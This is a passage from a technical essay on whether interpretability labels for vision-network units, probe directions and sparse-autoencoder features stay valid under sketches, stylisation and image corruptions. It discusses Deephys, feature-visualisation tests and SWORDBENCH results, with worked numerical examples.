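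Pencil hatching in a sketch can activate the "fur" unit where there is no fur. Blur can erase the fine lines of a dog's fur, so the unit's activation stays low even though fur is present. Both errors can occur without the abnormally strong activations that *ReAct* clips.

Suppose 50 of 100 clean photographs contain fur, and a unit's activation exceeds a threshold on 90% of those and 5% of the rest. About 95% of the images above the threshold then contain fur. If hatching raises the 5% to 60%, only 60% of the images above the threshold contain fur. If blur instead lowers the 90% to 20%, 80% of the images above the threshold still contain fur, but the unit misses 40 of the 50 images that do.

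### Coloured digits

In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) present a tool that shows each unit's highest-activating images from a familiar set and a shifted set side by side. They first tried it on a case with a known answer. They gave each class of MNIST digits its own colour and trained a small convolutional network with 50 units in its penultimate layer. Colour and shape always agree in these images, so the images alone cannot show which of the two a unit uses.

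Units 2 and 34 both responded most strongly to pink 5s. When Sarkar and colleagues swapped the colours between digits, unit 2 kept responding to the shape of the 5, whereas unit 34 responded to other digits that were now pink. Unit 4, which had seemed to detect green 0s, also responded to the colour rather than the shape.

The highest activation on the recoloured digits was 71.3% of its original value for unit 2, 83.5% for unit 34 and 91% for unit 4. Units 34 and 4, whose labels were misleading, kept more of their original activation than unit 2, whose label still fitted the shape. Among these three units, a strong activation was not a reliable sign that the label still held.

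Entirely new colours caused misses instead. Unit 21 responded to dark yellow digits. Its highest activation was 83.6% of the original when that colour was still present, but only 23.4% with the new colours.

To summarise such changes over all units, Sarkar and colleagues compute two scores. Let a_c be a unit's average activation over familiar images of class c, and b_c its average over shifted images of the same class. The scores are

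novelty = max_c a_c − max_c b_c,

spuriousness = 1 − |ρ(a, b)|,

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of class averages. They keep the novelty score only for units where it is positive.

Suppose a unit's average activation is 8 for photographs of retrievers, 3 for Labradors and 1 for parachutes. If the averages for sketches are 4, 2 and 1, novelty is 4 because the maximum falls from 8 to 4, and spuriousness is 0 because the classes stay in the same order. If the sketch averages are instead 3, 1 and 8, the maximum is still 8, but the correlation with the photograph averages is −0.5 and spuriousness is 0.5.

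The name "novelty" is confusing, because the score is positive only when a unit's strongest average response falls. It therefore measures misses and leaves out units that respond more strongly to something new. It would also rise if all features became weaker by the same factor, even if every label still held. The spuriousness score can't distinguish a complete reversal from no change. If the averages in the example reversed to 1, 3 and 8, the correlation would be −1, and taking the absolute value would make spuriousness 0.

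Sarkar and colleagues plot the distribution of both scores and describe them in words, which the table summarises.

| Training images | Shifted images | Novelty | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colours swapped between digits | Low | High |
| Coloured digits | New colours | High | Medium |
| Coloured digits | All colours shifted by a constant | Very low | Very low |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Low | Low |
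| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Low | Low |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Medium | High |
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | High | Somewhat lower than for sketches |

### Photographs, sketches and stylised images

CIFAR-10.2 is a newer collection of photographs from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A ResNet-18 does about 10% worse on it, yet its units respond to nearly the same things as before, so the labels given to units can still hold when accuracy drops. Sarkar and colleagues found that many of the images the network confused, such as planes and dogs, were mislabelled or difficult. They do not report how many were mislabelled, so it is unclear how much of the drop the mislabelled images explain.

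The ImageNet example uses three randomly chosen units of another ResNet-18. In photographs, one responds to animals in water, one to old buildings and one to hourglasses and similar shapes. In sketches, the units respond to much the same subjects, and their highest activations are 61%, 87% and 82% of those for photographs. The labels still mostly fit without colour, although the hourglass unit also responds to parts of animals in the sketches.

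Misclassified images can show that a unit's label is inaccurate. The network classified both a sketch of a soccer ball and a stylised bottle cap as honeycombs. Unit 243, which responds mostly to honeycombs in photographs, was among the most active units for both images. A soccer ball has hexagonal panels, so "hexagonal pattern" may be a better label for the unit than "honeycomb". If so, the unit's meaning did not change, and the original label was too narrow.

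This does not establish that unit 243 caused either mistake. The tool ranks units by their activation relative to their highest clean activation, but a unit's effect on a logit also depends on its output weight. Setting unit 243 to zero and checking whether "honeycomb" still comes first would be a more direct test.

Training a ResNet-50 on stylised images made its units more consistent on stylised images. After this training, sketches had the highest scores of the three test sets on both measures, so training on one style did not make the labels reliable for another. A convolutional vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs had scores similar to those of the ResNets, but each of its units seemed to respond to several things. Such units are hard to label even on clean images. The tool sets negative activations to zero, which could hide information in networks whose features are not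 rectified.

### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation uses optimisation, rather than a search through photographs, to show what strongly activates a unit. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that unit's activation. Rombach and colleagues used a different method on stylised photographs, turning a whole feature vector back into a picture.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these synthetic pictures in the same way as natural ones. They used the output units of Inception-V1, an early convolutional network, because each output unit has a known class. A good visualisation for "cat" should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. At each layer they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations of two pictures, then rescaled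 it:

S = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If s_vis is 0.32, s_same is 0.50 and s_diff is 0.30, then S is 0.1, so the visualisations correlate with photographs of their own class only slightly more than photographs of other classes do.

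The similarity measure S was close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers. It rose only in the last third, near the unit that the visualisations were made to activate. Other similarity measures gave the same result. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, because comparing every pair of photographs at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years.

The same group also proves that a unit's extreme activations are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and which inputs produce them. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the unit's other activations from this knowledge can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint, because two functions can share both extremes and differ completely in between. If the activations range from 0 to 10, that worst-case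 error is 5.

The argument also applies to labels based on the natural images that activate a unit most, as in *Deephys*. It is a worst-case result, and in experiments people do predict better than chance which photographs will activate a unit. But those experiments used photographs with very high or very low activations. Their results are least informative about the middle range, which includes a sketch that activates a unit at 60% of its maximum.

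### The control with shifted photographs

Visualisations do not look like photographs, so they might fail the test only because they differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two datasets of natural photographs. ImageNet-V2 lowers the accuracy of standard networks by roughly 10–15%, and NINCO contains only images from classes the networks were not trained on.

Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines, s_same and s_diff, from pairs of photographs within each collection, and kept the old values for the visualisations. Photographs of the same class in these collections still activated similar units, which they should not have done if an ordinary shift were enough to disrupt the processing. Throughout most of the network, two such photographs produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class did. The researchers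 conclude that simple distribution shifts are not enough to explain the result, unless the visualisations are shifted far more than even the NINCO photographs.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. It used a small circuit that makes a unit respond to feathers in natural images while the unit's visualisation shows something else, such as a doughnut. A detector in the circuit switches between the two behaviours depending on whether the input is natural or synthetic. With this circuit installed, Inception-V1 made the same prediction as before on 99.5% of the ImageNet-V2 photographs and 98.6% of the NINCO photographs. The detector had evidently learned a difference between natural and synthetic images that these natural shifts rarely reproduce.

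However, the control compares shifted photographs with each other, while the original test compares visualisations with clean photographs. The control could therefore miss a shift that changes every photograph's activations in the same way. Suppose every clean retriever produces the activations (3, 2, 1) and every foggy one produces (1, 2, 3). Two foggy retrievers have a correlation of 1, but a foggy and a clean one have a correlation of −1.

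The two collections also contain no corruptions or style changes. The control is good evidence of a problem specific to feature visualisations, but much weaker evidence that the network processes a foggy photograph like a clean one. Applying the same correlation to ImageNet-C and its clean originals could test this.

### Directions that represent a corruption

A concept may correspond to a direction that combines many units. To find such a direction, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the concept from activations without it. If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the score vᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in the features h. Removing the concept means subtracting that component:

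h′ = h − (vᵀh) v.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compare 16 ways of finding v in the final features of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP (like CLIP, trained on pictures and captions) in *SWORDBENCH*. In their tests on ImageNet-C, the concept is the corruption itself. They take 500 pairs of clean and corrupted photographs, find a direction that separates the two groups' features, and remove it from the features of new corrupted photographs. They use ten ImageNet classes and leave out severity 5, which often hides the object.

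For SigLIP, most methods detected shot noise and glass blur almost perfectly. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure the effect of removal by dividing the accuracy loss that remains afterward by the loss the alteration originally caused. If noise lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% and removal raises it to 79%, the ratio is 16/20, or 0.8, so removal recovered 20% of the loss. The table gives their results converted to the share recovered. Its first two columns are for photographs with a semi-transparent word printed over them.

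| Method of finding the direction | "Husky" over cats (%) | "Church" over goldfish (%) | Shot noise (%) | Glass blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest-margin linear boundary (SVM) | 61 | 31 | −10 | 0 |
| Difference between the group means | 89 | 81 | 4 | 9 |
| Each feature weighted by how well it separates the groups (AurA) | 89 | 51 | 4 | 19 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | −260 | −160 | 7 | 9 |
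| Main direction of the differences within pairs (LAT) | 96 | 85 | −60 | −50 |

Negative values mean that removal reduced accuracy. With only 50 test photographs per class, the figures for words depend on a few changed predictions, but they differ greatly from those for the corruptions. Removing the right direction recovers most of the accuracy lost to a printed word, but at most about a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise or blur. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that PCA gives optimal steering on ImageNet-C, which is hard to reconcile with recoveries of 7% and 9%.

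A direction can be useful for detecting a corruption but poor for removing its effects. This is probably because a corruption shifts each image's features partly in a shared direction and partly in a direction specific to that image. Suppose noise moves every image's features 5 units along a shared direction v and another 3 units in an image-specific direction. The shared shift makes the noise easy to detect, but removing it leaves the image-specific shift in place. If the classifier hardly uses v, removing it also has little effect on accuracy. Detail lost to the corruption may further limit the recovery.

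A direction can also encode information beyond its labeled attribute, even in uncorrupted images. In DINOv2 features of faces, removing the difference-of-means direction for an attribute such as eyeglasses lowered male/female classification accuracy by an average of 15 points on faces without that attribute. Removing the SVM direction instead lowered it by only 0.02 points.

These experiments do not test whether a direction for "fur", learned on clean photographs, still indicates fur under noise. Such a test would need to measure more than how well the scores rank the images. For example, a probe might score images 4 with fur and 0 without, and use a threshold of 2. If noise lowers every score by 3, the scores become 1 and −3. Images with fur still rank above those without, but every score is now below the threshold, so the probe detects no fur.

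Probe accuracy on shifted images often doesn't show whether learned features can still be interpreted. High accuracy in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, for instance, shows that a layer still contains class information, but not that any particular direction has kept its meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders on corrupted images

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labelled concepts. It turns an activation h into a longer list z in which only a few entries are above zero, then computes a reconstruction ĥ from z. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately using few entries. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to the patch vectors of vision transformers and uses the learned features to find images with similar content. A person can then label a feature by looking at those images.

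The autoencoders in *SWORDBENCH* turn 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which at most 64 can be active for one image. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained them on web images and measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstructions capture (R²).

| Model | R², clean photographs | R², corrupted photographs | Share left unexplained, clean → corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.92 | 0.87 | 8 → 13 |
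| DINOv2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 16 → 24 |
| SigLIP | 0.93 | 0.91 | 7 → 9 |

Corruption increases the unexplained share of variance by about half in CLIP and DINOv2, and by less in SigLIP. For CLIP and SigLIP, photographs with printed words give the same R² values as corrupted photographs. Reconstruction error therefore does not distinguish the effect of a printed word, which is easy to remove, from the effects of noise and blur, which are much harder to remove.

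R² also depends on how varied the activations are. With a variance of 100 and an average squared error of 8, R² is 0.92. If a corruption made the images more alike and lowered the variance to 62, the same error would give an R² of 0.87. Some of the decline in R² could therefore occur even if the reconstructions were just as accurate.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) changes CLIP's activations along an autoencoder's sparse features to improve classification. These changes can reduce accuracy when the autoencoder represents the new images poorly, so the method measures reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (1 − R²) and uses unmodified CLIP when this is too high. Where the changes would have reduced accuracy, the check applied them to fewer images, and accuracy moved back towards that of unmodified CLIP. Most of the gains remained where reconstruction was reliable.

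An unexplained fraction above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than using the average activation. In *SWORDBENCH*, the fraction for corrupted photographs is only 0.09 to 0.24, so a threshold of 1 would accept all three models' activations. A useful threshold for corruptions would have to be much lower and would probably have to differ between models, because DINOv2's unexplained fraction is higher on clean photographs than CLIP's is on corrupted ones.

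Feature labels can be wrong for a corrupted image even when the autoencoder reconstructs its activations perfectly. Suppose a clean photograph of a retriever activates a feature labelled "fur", while a noisy copy activates one labelled "gravel" to the same degree. The autoencoder can reconstruct both activations exactly, so the reconstruction error would not reveal that "gravel" is the wrong label for the dog. Detecting this requires comparing each corrupted photograph with its clean original, feature by feature.
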